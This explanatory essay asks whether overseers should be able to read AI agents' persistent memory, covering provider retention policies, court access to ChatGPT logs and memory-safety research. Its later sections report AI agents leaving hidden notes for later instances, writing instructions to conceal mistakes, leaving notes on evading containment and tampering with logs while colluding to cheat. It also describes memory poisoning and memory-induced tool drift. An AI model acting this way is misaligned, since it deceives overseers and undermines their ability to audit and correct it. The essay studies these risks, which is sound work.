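# Should overseers be able to read an AI agent's persistent memory?

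## What is an agent's persistent memory, and who counts as an overseer?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, often over many steps and sessions. It might book travel, answer a company's customers or maintain a piece of software. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, proposes each step, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists memory, web browsers and control of a computer among the tools that developers give agents so that they can pursue goals with much less human help. The term "agent" has no settled legal meaning. The EU's AI Act does not define it, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, although an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

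Persistent memory is information that an agent keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones. Without it, the agent works only from the text currently given to the model and carries nothing into the next session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on anything it accumulated before the current prompt or task. An agent that runs once a day can therefore count as always-on, while one that runs continuously but erases its memory between requests does not.

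If an agent starts blank each time, someone checking it needs to look at little more than its current instructions and actions. Once something from last March can steer or authorise what the agent does today, that is no longer enough, and the checker will naturally ask to see the memory. Whether overseers should be able to read it is disputed because it also holds what people told the agent in confidence, some of it about other people, and giving one reader access may let others in.

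### What the memory holds

The usual terms for kinds of memory come from psychology. Episodic memory is memory of events one took part in, and semantic memory is memory of facts. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives the example of recalling a trip to Paris, which is episodic, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which is semantic. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Agents have rough counterparts of all three: logs of what happened, stored facts, and procedures that worked before. Ding and colleagues treat preferences as a separate kind of memory, because a fact is evidence for the model to weigh while a preference is a standing instruction.

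They also argue that "memory" is too narrow for what an overseer should care about. Agents carry forward open tasks, permissions, saved credentials and conditions that trigger an action, which few people would call memories. But unlike a stored fact, a credential can by itself keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

An invented example will make this concrete. Ines and Rob share a household agent that orders groceries, pays bills and keeps the calendar. Six of its entries are these:

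| Short name | What the entry contains | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment | Ines, cardiology clinic, Tuesday 10:20, bring list of medicines | Event involving a user |
| The secret | Walter next door lost his job in January; his wife does not know | Fact about a third party |
| The grocery rule | No pork; deliver after six | Preference |
| The login | User name and password for the family's online pharmacy account | Credential |
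| The shortcut | Repeat orders go through faster without the confirmation step | Learned procedure |
| The boiler job | Book the boiler service before 31 March; Rob allows up to €200 without asking | Open task with a permission |

Walter is not a user and never agreed to have his information stored; Ines mentioned his trouble while asking the agent to send a card. A stranger might infer a religion from the grocery rule, even though it looks harmless. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts the unintended inference of "special category" data, such as health or religion, among the new risks of agents.

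The agent recorded the shortcut without being told to, after a few orders went through more quickly that way. Ding and colleagues describe research on this kind of accumulation, in which a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes, over many ordinary exchanges, permission to skip confirmation on purchases. Of the six entries, this is probably the one a safety-minded overseer would most want to find, and it contains nothing private. The entry about the boiler job has a different weakness, because it still authorises €200 even if Rob changes his mind.

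### Where it lives

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent memory into three forms. Token-level memory consists of separate units outside the model that a person can read and change. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in small sets of extra weights attached to the model. Latent memory is stored in the numerical states that the model computes as it runs, which a system can save and reuse but a person cannot read as text.

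Most agent memory so far is readable. OpenClaw, for example, is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), it keeps one file for the agent's personality and guidelines and another for accumulated knowledge, both in plaintext (readable, unencrypted form), and loads them at startup. Passwords and access tokens are also stored in plaintext. Anyone who can alter the memory files can change the agent's behaviour from then on, and planting content to do this is called memory poisoning. OpenClaw also has a small database. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes its contents as pieces of text, each paired with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. This lets the agent find an appointment by searching for "doctor" even if the entry doesn't contain that word.

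Commercial products divide the work of managing memory differently. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only issues requests to view, create, edit, rename or delete files. The developer's own application carries out these requests on storage the developer controls. Other products generate memory from past chats. One such Anthropic feature, which the software developer Simon Willison described in September 2025, gives users an editable summary of what it has retained. Memory notes can also outlast the chats. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the routine that deletes old files by age leaves the agent's automatic memory notes in place.

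*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that handle images as well as text, rates memory in the other two forms as generally more difficult to inspect, edit and trace back to particular observations. For example, a fact spread across millions of weights can't be deleted the way a database row can. Hu and colleagues also see an advantage, since memory that people cannot easily read offers some built-in privacy. It does, but it is also harder for overseers to read. The household agent's memory is easy to inspect because all six entries are text.

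### One entry from start to finish

Hu and colleagues describe the working of memory with three operations and a decision rule. Slightly simplified, with M for the whole store:

```
candidates = F(M, what just happened)
new M      = E(candidates)
m          = R(M, observation, task)
action     = π(observation, m, task)
```

Formation (F) selects information that might be useful later. Evolution (E) merges it with existing memory, resolves conflicts and discards some entries. Retrieval (R) selects an extract, m, relevant to the current situation, and the agent's policy (π) turns the extract, the observation and the task into an action. Because the policy receives m, not the whole store, M, an overseer who reads all of M sees every entry that could have influenced an action but cannot tell which ones did unless somebody also logged m.

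In February Ines forwards the clinic's letter about the appointment, and the agent summarizes its page and a half in one line. The agent may filter out sensitive information at this point. Anthropic tells developers that Claude usually refuses to write such information to memory files, and advises those who want a stronger guarantee to strip it out themselves. But a household calendar needs to include medical appointments, so I'll assume the agent saves the line.

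Some weeks later a routine tidy-up merges the line with a pharmacy order and a note about a cancelled run, producing "Ines has a heart condition, avoid early starts". Nobody told the agent this; it is an inference and may be wrong. The entry also no longer points to the letter, so it has lost its provenance, the record of where an item came from, when, and how it changed. Ding and colleagues regard this as a standard drawback of summarising, which turns many entries with sources into one without a source.

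Then Rob asks the agent to arrange a delivery for Tuesday morning. The agent retrieves the appointment from its memory, picks Wednesday instead, and orders Ines a taxi for Tuesday. When the clinic moves the visit to Thursday, the agent corrects the entry, but the taxi still comes on Tuesday unless something links the booking to that entry.

Afterwards Ines tells the agent to forget all of it, and it deletes the line. The sentence about her heart survives in the summary, the embedding may remain in the search database, and the taxi firm has its own record. Ding and colleagues use the term "deletion propagation" for the missing step, carrying a deletion through to every copy and every summary made from the original. In the systems they reviewed, forgetting more often meant editing a single index, or letting old entries drop in the search rankings while keeping them in the store.

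Researchers have studied these stages very unevenly. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages each one deals with, and a work could count under several. Retrieval appeared in 269 works, writing in 200, audit (reconstructing the entries behind a given action) in 88, forgetting in 66, and rollback (undoing what a bad entry caused) in 27. No work reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. The team also coded for properties of stored items. Authority, meaning who or what permits an entry to influence an action, was the rarest of these, appearing in 72 works.

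These numbers are rough. The team presents the corpus as a scoped map, not a census, and the labels come from a single coding pass. On a blind sample of 236 works, agreement with a second coder was 0.82 for stages and 0.74 for properties. The direction still looks solid, because most of the search rounds targeted work on governance and related fields, which should have inflated that side of the count. The gap is also narrowing, as the share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

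Ding and colleagues argue that someone has to govern state that lasts and has consequences, but they accept that their complaint about neglect does not apply to short-lived state. This is their response to the objection that the neglect is sensible because a wrong preference can be overwritten and most of what agents keep is disposable. Their distinction seems right for the household agent, whose login and shortcut need an audit trail but whose grocery rule does not. An overseer who gains access today may well find legible text with no record of who authorised an entry or when the agent last used it.

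### Overseers, and what they mean by reading

From here on, "overseer" means anyone with a duty or power to check an agent. That covers the user, the operator (the business or person who configures and deploys the agent), the provider (the company that runs the model and usually stores the memory), outside evaluators, regulators and courts. These roles can overlap, as when Rob sets up OpenClaw on a computer in the hall and is both user and operator. People in these roles can also have conflicting interests, even within one home, since Ines may not want Rob to see the sentence about her heart. What each overseer has a legal or contractual right to read is a separate question.

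"Read" covers at least five things. An overseer can open the full text. It can run a search and see only the entries that match. It can put a yes-or-no question, such as whether any entry tells the agent to skip a confirmation, and learn nothing beyond the answer. It can ask for an aggregate statistic over many agents. Or it can ask the agent what it remembers and take the reply as given. Different overseers would have different uses for these:

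| Overseer | A question about the household agent | Reading that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| User | What has it kept about me? | Full text, or an editable summary |
| Operator | Why did an order go out unconfirmed? | Search for entries about orders |
| Provider | How many agents have picked up the same shortcut? | Aggregate statistic |
| Outside evaluator | Does any entry tell the agent to bypass a check? | Yes-or-no check, then the text of the matching entry |
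| Regulator | Does it hold health data it has no need for? | Yes-or-no check or statistic |
| Court | What was on record on the day of a disputed purchase? | Full text of certain entries, with dates |

The right-hand column omits the agent's own report because any of the six could ask for it and none should rely on it alone. The report is easy to obtain and exposes little, but the system under inspection produces the evidence, and DeChant names deception as one of the risks that come with better memory. Editable summaries of the kind Willison described share some of this weakness because they are a model's description of the record.

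Even to give the regulator an answer as narrow as "yes", a program has to read every entry, including Walter's secret, and the owner of the machine it runs on may be able to see those entries too. One proposal is to run the program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles plaintext so that only someone with the right key, essentially a very long secret number, can unscramble it. Much confusion comes from asking whether data is encrypted without asking who has the key. If a provider encrypts every memory it stores but holds all the keys, Ines is protected from a thief who steals a disk, but not from the provider or anyone who can compel it or break into its key store.

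End-to-end encryption means that only the users hold the keys, so the company that carries or stores the data cannot read it. Many messaging apps work this way. If the household agent's memory were encrypted this way, the provider could give a court only scrambled data, and Ines and Rob would lose the memory if they lost their keys.

In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of a decryption key for later authorised use. The third party might be an employer who needs business files after someone leaves, or an agency that releases keys on a court order. Exceptional access is a broader term for access to protected data by someone outside the original exchange, usually a government with legal authority. Escrow is one way to provide it, and has to be set up before anyone needs it. Some countries rely instead on laws that compel people to surrender their keys on demand. This avoids storing copies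 of keys, but fails if the person has lost the key or refuses.

An agent's memory can be stored encrypted on disk, and Anthropic lists encrypted files as one of the storage options developers can use for its memory tool. But the model works on readable text, so before the household agent can plan around the appointment, the application has to decrypt the entry and send it in plaintext to wherever the model runs.

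## Who can read agent memory today?

The model needs plaintext, so the company that runs it sees at least the extracts that the agent retrieves. In most consumer services that company also stores the memory and holds the encryption keys. If Ines and Rob had bought their household agent as a finished product from one of the large providers, the provider could technically read all six entries. No government would have to order it to build a way in, as Britain ordered Apple to do for encrypted backups. The company's own rules are the main limit on what it reads, though laws sometimes forbid reading and sometimes require it.

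Even if Rob keeps the files at home, extracts from them still go to Anthropic if his copy of OpenClaw uses a Claude model. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. Over a month of errands, OpenClaw would probably send Anthropic most of the six entries.

### What users see, and what stays after deletion

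Companies revise their terms every few months, so the dates matter. The consumer terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *How long do you store my data?*; Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying Q&A; and Microsoft's help page for the consumer version of Copilot.

| Service and date of the text | What the user can see | Normal retention | What can stay after a deletion |
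|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 29 October 2026 | A summary, or in some accounts a list of saved memories | Saved memories stay until the user deletes them | Logs of deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days |
| Claude, 31 August 2026 (memory) and 10 July 2026 (chats) | A list of topics, each of which opens as text | Chats and memories stay until the user deletes them | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged; memories made from a deleted chat |
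| Gemini, 5 May 2026 | Saved instructions and past chats | 18 months for chats, unless the user picks another period | Chats that a human reviewer has read, for up to 3 years |
| Copilot, 15 August 2026 | Remembered details, which the user can edit | 18 months for conversations | Past conversations, if the user only turns personalisation off |

Users can't always see everything an agent remembers. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers, because it can leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources the product doesn't display individually. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. Anthropic, by contrast, says its settings page shows exactly what Claude remembers. For most users, that page has replaced the single summary that Willison described in 2025.

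Deletion works differently in each product, so someone who learned to manage one could easily get another wrong. To remove her cardiology appointment from ChatGPT, Ines would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any copy in the summary, her files or a connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" stops ChatGPT from bringing the appointment up but leaves the source in place. To stop Gemini from drawing on the chat, she would delete it. Deleting the chat is not enough with Claude, because Anthropic keeps memories after the user deletes the conversation that produced them. An older version of Claude's memory feature dropped deleted conversations from its summary within a day.

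The companies also filter what goes into memory. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. Microsoft describes a similar filter for Copilot, except in its separate health feature. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise answers. These filters work by category, so they might catch the appointment but still let Walter's secret through. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics does not include losing a job, and Claude is meant to remember the people in a user's life.

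Google's experimental Gemini Agent can use a browser hosted by Google, which saves cookies containing the user's website logins to make later tasks go more smoothly. The user can clear these cookies, which signs the browser out of every site. Like the household agent's pharmacy login, they would be missed by someone who looked only at a list of remembered facts.

### When the provider's staff may look

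All four companies reserve some right to read, but under different conditions. Google has human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats to improve its products and enforce its rules. It disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them, and it advises people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops review for product improvement, but Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours, and reviewers may still read them to protect the company, its users and the public. Microsoft doesn't let consumers opt out of human review of Copilot conversations.

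OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, and *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, both allow the company to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, crime and misuse. Even when a user turns memory off, "limited safety and security uses" of their context continue in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's help page on memory.

By default, Anthropic employees cannot open consumer conversations. The exceptions are when a user shares a conversation as part of feedback, or when designated members of the trust and safety team need it to enforce the company's usage policy. This is the narrowest of the four rules, but ordinary users cannot check that the company follows it.

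Some of Anthropic's business customers can find out when an Anthropic employee views their retained content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, in its text of 16 June 2026, describes a log that records each viewing within two business days. Each entry gives the reason, which is either a safety review or the response to an incident, and the employee's department but not their name. The log omits automated processing, so an empty log means that no person has viewed the content, but classifiers may have scanned all of it. Customers have to ask for the log. Anthropic does not offer it for consumer plans or for the Claude apps that office workers use, so Ines and Rob couldn't get it.

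Safety concerns can override a promise not to keep data. Some businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not retain their prompts or the model's replies. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, even for most of these customers. Anthropic's stated reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request separately and keeps nothing will miss it. The same reasoning applies to agent memory, which also links events that look harmless individually. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read the retained data, mainly when automated systems flag something, and their access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

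Customers who manage their own encryption keys don't fully shut the provider out either. Anthropic lets some business customers manage the key that protects their stored data, but its systems use that key in normal operation. If a safety review finds severely harmful content that an investigation needs, Anthropic can re-encrypt that content with a different key. The customer's log records the re-encryption.

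### Accounts that belong to an employer

On business accounts, the reader is often the employer rather than the provider. According to an older page of Microsoft's documentation for workplace Copilot, neither people nor software has standing access to customer data for abuse monitoring. In a text dated 14 May 2026, Microsoft explains that workplace Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. The employer's administrators can search, export and delete these memories with the tools they already use for legal requests, and they can also read temporary chats.

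OpenAI tells people who join a business account that the account's administrators may be able to access their content. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* adds that administrators may export, audit and retain it. This access may be fairly new for some customers. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded a revision of OpenAI's enterprise terms on 28 May 2026 that let administrators view employees' conversations. Previously, only the employees could view them. When someone merges a personal account into a company workspace, their memories merge as well, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*.

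Anthropic says that owners of a business account cannot view or edit a member's individual memories. But it says on the same page that administrators can export conversation history, and that these exports include memory entries. In practice, the restriction seems to make memories harder to browse casually but not impossible to read.

An employer who does read the memory may find no record of how an entry got there, since workplace Copilot does not record memory actions in the audit log and Anthropic does not log members' edits to their memories. Copilot administrators also cannot restrict what it remembers or set a time limit on its memories. A company that deletes chats after three months will still have the memories made from them.

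### Warrants, subpoenas and data rights

A provider that can read the memory can also be made to hand it over. In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. To get the content of stored communications from a provider, police generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. A subpoena is easier to obtain and can get basic account records, such as a name and payment details. Congress wrote the Act with email and remote storage in mind, and it is not obvious how the Act applies to a note that a program wrote about its user. OpenAI's policies allow it to share data to meet a legal obligation, and to keep data it would otherwise delete if a lawful subpoena requires it.

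A civil lawsuit can also give the opposing side access to an agent's memory. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side must give the other the relevant evidence it holds. If Ines sued the pharmacy over a mistaken order, the pharmacy's lawyers could ask her for an export from her assistant, and Claude's exports include all memory data. If the provider is sued, its records about other people can also become evidence.

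In the European Union, the user has the strongest claim to read an agent's memory. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, to correct it and, in many circumstances, to have it erased. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that stored memory usually sits in a searchable database, where a company can carry out such requests much more easily than in a trained model. They also treat wrong inferences as a legal problem, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The agent's conclusion that "Ines has a heart condition" is still data about Ines. California law likewise counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

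The right of access therefore covers the personal data the company holds, even if the settings page doesn't show it. OpenAI may hold more than ChatGPT's summary shows. In its European policy, OpenAI promises to remove deleted data within 30 days, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties, and it keeps a record of the erasure request. The GDPR also lets a data protection authority demand any personal data it needs for an investigation, so a European regulator can already read agent memory when investigating a case.

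For safety reasons, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. A household agent that orders groceries would probably not count as high-risk. A log of events also differs from memory. It might record that an order went out without confirmation but not the stored shortcut that caused it.

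### The ChatGPT logs in court

The clearest example of a court granting access to stored conversations is a copyright dispute that did not involve the people whose chats became evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its journalism in AI systems, and other publishers and authors have brought related claims.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a timeline from one side of the case, says that the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in the same month. OpenAI fought the order and reports that it has since restored users' control over their chats. While the order applied, the legal exception in OpenAI's policy overrode the 30-day rule for people who had no part in the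 lawsuit.

The parties then argued over how many conversations the plaintiffs could examine. The number became 20 million, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Business, education and developer customers were not affected. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that December that Wang had found the anonymised records relevant to the case.

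District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, holding that Wang had adequately balanced user privacy against relevance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) presents the ruling as a guide to how federal courts now weigh the two. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections Wang had cited: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting what the parties could do with the material. OpenAI complied, and says it set up the plaintiffs' access so they could not copy or print data unrelated to the case. It also complains that Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another lawsuit.

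In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By early July the news organisations were asking for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them for the plaintiffs' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). At the start of November the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). That ruling will concern copyright, and the plaintiffs have already had access to the chats.

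The dispute was about conversation logs, but it also bears on agent memory. OpenAI's rejected offer was a version of reading by search. The plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent to run that search, and the later accusation about hidden search tools suggests they had little trust in OpenAI. An overseer who accepts search results from the provider under investigation has the same problem.

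The protections also suited this case. The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT tends to produce, so it hardly mattered who was typing. A court examining a disputed purchase by the household agent would want the entries of two named people on a given day. Removing their names would defeat the purpose, and a sample would be no use. The only protection left would be the order restricting what the parties may do with the material, and it would not stop the opposing lawyers from reading about Ines's heart. The New York rulings therefore offer much less reassurance about an individual's memory than they might seem to.

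### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators have gained considerable access in recent months. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) by giving access to four organisations, including METR, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

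Employee-level access doesn't necessarily include access to users' memories. Anthropic's employees cannot open consumer conversations by default, so if the same rule applies to METR's staff, they can study how the company's models use memory without reading what any customer has stored. That is probably enough for many safety questions, since an evaluator can fill a test agent's memory with invented entries. Such a test wouldn't reveal a habit that agents pick up only over months of use in real households, such as the shortcut.

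Microsoft already allows outsiders to read real conversations for a narrower purpose. According to its page for consumers, external research organisations that work with Microsoft can review Copilot logs to learn, for example, how people look for extremist content.

### After someone has read something alarming

Reading can create a duty to act, though the United States has few clear duties of this kind. Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. For most other dangers, such as a planned attack, the companies' published terms allow them to act but do not commit them to it. Under its policies, OpenAI "may" share data with authorities to protect the safety of its users or the public. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent can also receive an alert when OpenAI detects a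 serious safety concern. Google notes that the law sometimes requires it to report problems that reviewers find in users' feedback.

In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality. The case is a precedent for requiring more of AI providers, since a provider whose reviewer has read a specific threat is in a similar position and may be the only party that knows. But a reviewer, unlike a therapist, has not met the person and cannot ask them questions. The reviewer has a few lines of text and perhaps thousands of other cases waiting, so a strict duty would probably cause providers to send many harmless people's private notes to the police. If the duty began only when a person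 had seen the entry, providers could also avoid it by looking less often.

Stored memory can make the reviewer's judgement harder because an entry may lose its original context. Suppose Rob drafts a crime story with the agent's help, and a later tidy-up of its memory reduces the draft to "Rob is planning to hurt a neighbour". A reviewer who saw the original chat would know it was fiction. But under Anthropic's current rules for Claude, a memory can outlive the chat it came from, and if Rob has deleted the draft, the reviewer may have only that sentence to go on. Before a provider reports anyone based on a memory entry, it should at least have to look for the source, and tell whoever receives the report if it could not find one.

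## What can an overseer learn from memory that behaviour alone does not show?

Suppose Rob notices that a repeat order went out without confirmation. He can't tell why from the order alone. The shop may have changed its checkout page, Ines may have approved the order on her phone, or the agent may have followed the shortcut it saved weeks earlier. If it was the shortcut, the same thing will probably happen with the next purchase, and Rob could prevent that by deleting one line from the agent's memory, once he has found it.

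Safety researchers want to read agents' memory for much the same reason. DeChant set out the case in January 2025, when few AI systems kept any record of what they had done. An agent that remembers events can sustain a more elaborate deception, because it can keep track of what it did and what it told people. It may retain things its user wants forgotten. It also becomes harder to predict, since nobody knows what it will experience or how it will reuse the experience. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door and later tries to do the same, because it didn't understand that the neighbour had given permission. Memory also helps an agent understand its own situation, perhaps including when safety audits tend to happen.

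The evidence at the time was thin. In the experiment on deception that DeChant cited, GPT-4 under pressure deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning, a very crude form of memory. DeChant accepted that many of the risks had not yet appeared in deployed models.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) list more cases in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for later instances of itself, and OpenAI models, in their own working summaries, wrote instructions to conceal mistakes. Reuters reported another case in August 2026. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that it was unclear whether the agent's notes were meant for other agents or only for itself later in the same task. None of this shows how common such notes are, but an overseer who looked only at the finished work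 could easily have missed them.

DeChant also sees ways for memory to make agents safer. Agents increasingly work unsupervised, so their own record may be the best account of what they did. An overseer needs that account before asking why they did it. A government could check the memories of a system meant for peaceful purposes to see whether anyone had put it to military use. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything, but its own past is not online, so the people who run it can decide how much of that past it sees.

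### Four principles, tested on current agents

DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

Most agents' memories are already text, but DeChant also wants overseers to be able to ask the memory questions, such as "what was different this time?", and get accurate answers. Even then, an overseer can understand an entry without knowing how it affects the agent.

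Letting users delete memories protects their privacy, but it assumes that the user and the overseer want the same thing. If Rob had told the agent to stop asking Ines about purchases, he could delete the memory of that instruction before she saw it.

Detachable memory is most useful for finding what causes an agent's behaviour. An overseer can give the agent the same request with and without the memory and compare the results. But the agent may still carry information forward after its official memory is removed. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, some agents left notes in ordinary files instead.

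The ban on editing is the hardest principle to apply. DeChant proposes it because an agent rewarded for its reported performance might find it easier to change the record than to do better work. The worry is realistic. Greenblatt (2026) reported, after an outside investigation, that agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 tried to tamper with logs while helping each other cheat. But DeChant admits that the ban is in some tension with letting users change memories freely, and it conflicts even more with how current agents work. Claude, through its memory tool, and OpenClaw maintain their own notes, and some developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to teach agents when to add, update or delete entries. Under DeChant's ban, the household agent could not change its note of Ines's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday when the clinic rescheduled it.

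Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, suggest a compromise. The agent can change its working memory, but the system also keeps a separate append-only log, in which records can be added but never changed or deleted. An overseer can then compare the two. I think this is the best available reading of DeChant's principle, since it protects the evidence while still letting the agent revise its notes. However, the log also keeps Walter's secret after Ines has asked the agent to forget it.

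### Preferences that turn up in the wrong task

The case for inspection depends on memory changing what agents do. When an agent uses a tool, it fills in settings, such as how thoroughly to check data or who may see a file. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless-looking memory entries about preferences from a user's private life would alter those settings in professional tasks where the preferences are irrelevant. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The user's reading habits are no reason to run a quick check on the catalogue instead of a comprehensive one.

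The team built 105 scenarios, three for each pairing of five traits with seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The traits were impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, tolerance of risk and self-reliance. Each model did each task with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased memories, and repeated this five times. The team then calculated the degradation rate, which is the share of settings relevant to performance, safety, security or legal compliance that got worse compared with the model's choices without memory. If a tool has four such settings and three get worse, the rate is 0.75.

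Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. So most of the harm came from the content of the memories, not simply from the presence of extra text.

These figures measure how susceptible the models are in scenarios designed to cause drift, not how often drift happens in ordinary use. The researchers had a model write the scenarios and revise them repeatedly to cause as much drift as possible, and some memories shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped in biased memories from other scenarios, without the shared words, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The drift also persisted in three widely used memory systems. These often stored a preference as a general rule and dropped the personal context that would have helped the model recognise that it should ignore the preference.

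Real tools have similar settings. The team scanned 6,062 public tools and flagged about 10% as susceptible to drift. They could induce drift in 42 of 50 sampled tools that the scan had flagged and 3 of 50 that it had not. One flagged tool belonged to GitLab, a service for storing code. There, an agent with a relaxed attitude to risk switched a project from private to public, even though it held code subject to health privacy law. The test ran on a copy, so nothing was exposed.

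Neither defence the team tried solved the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. The other defence used a small model to filter out irrelevant memories before they reached the main model. This filter removed every biased memory from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One of the relevant memories was that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies vegetarianism.

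An overseer who saw only the catalogue task would have little reason to question the setting, which is valid, and the memory alone would show just a remark about novels. Connecting the two requires knowing which entries the agent retrieved for that task and, ideally, running the task again without them. Memory is therefore most informative when read alongside a record of behaviour.

### Trouble that builds up slowly

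Memory can cause harm even when none of it is biased. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing ordinary work over a long period. In one of their examples, an AI assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient and months later copies them into a reply to a different diabetic patient.

Watching behaviour over time is a poor way to detect this. The team ran an email agent with memory on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and counted unsafe replies. The count rose, but it also rose for an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company failed. An overseer who saw only the first agent's replies could have blamed its memory for a trend that came largely from the emails.

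To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of the memory at intervals and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate of these replies reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old material, and mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that favours recent entries. The researchers chose requests that were prone to trouble, so everyday rates would be lower. OpenClaw also exposed passwords and other credentials more often as routine notes piled up, and no agent in these tests flagged the problem.

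Access to memory also gives an overseer earlier warning of violations. The team built a monitor that read each request and the extracts retrieved for it, before the agent had written a reply. It caught 97.0% of the coming violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office, but judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Still, detecting violations from replies alone would be harder, because the monitor would have to recognise that an otherwise sensible paragraph about diabetes described the wrong patient.

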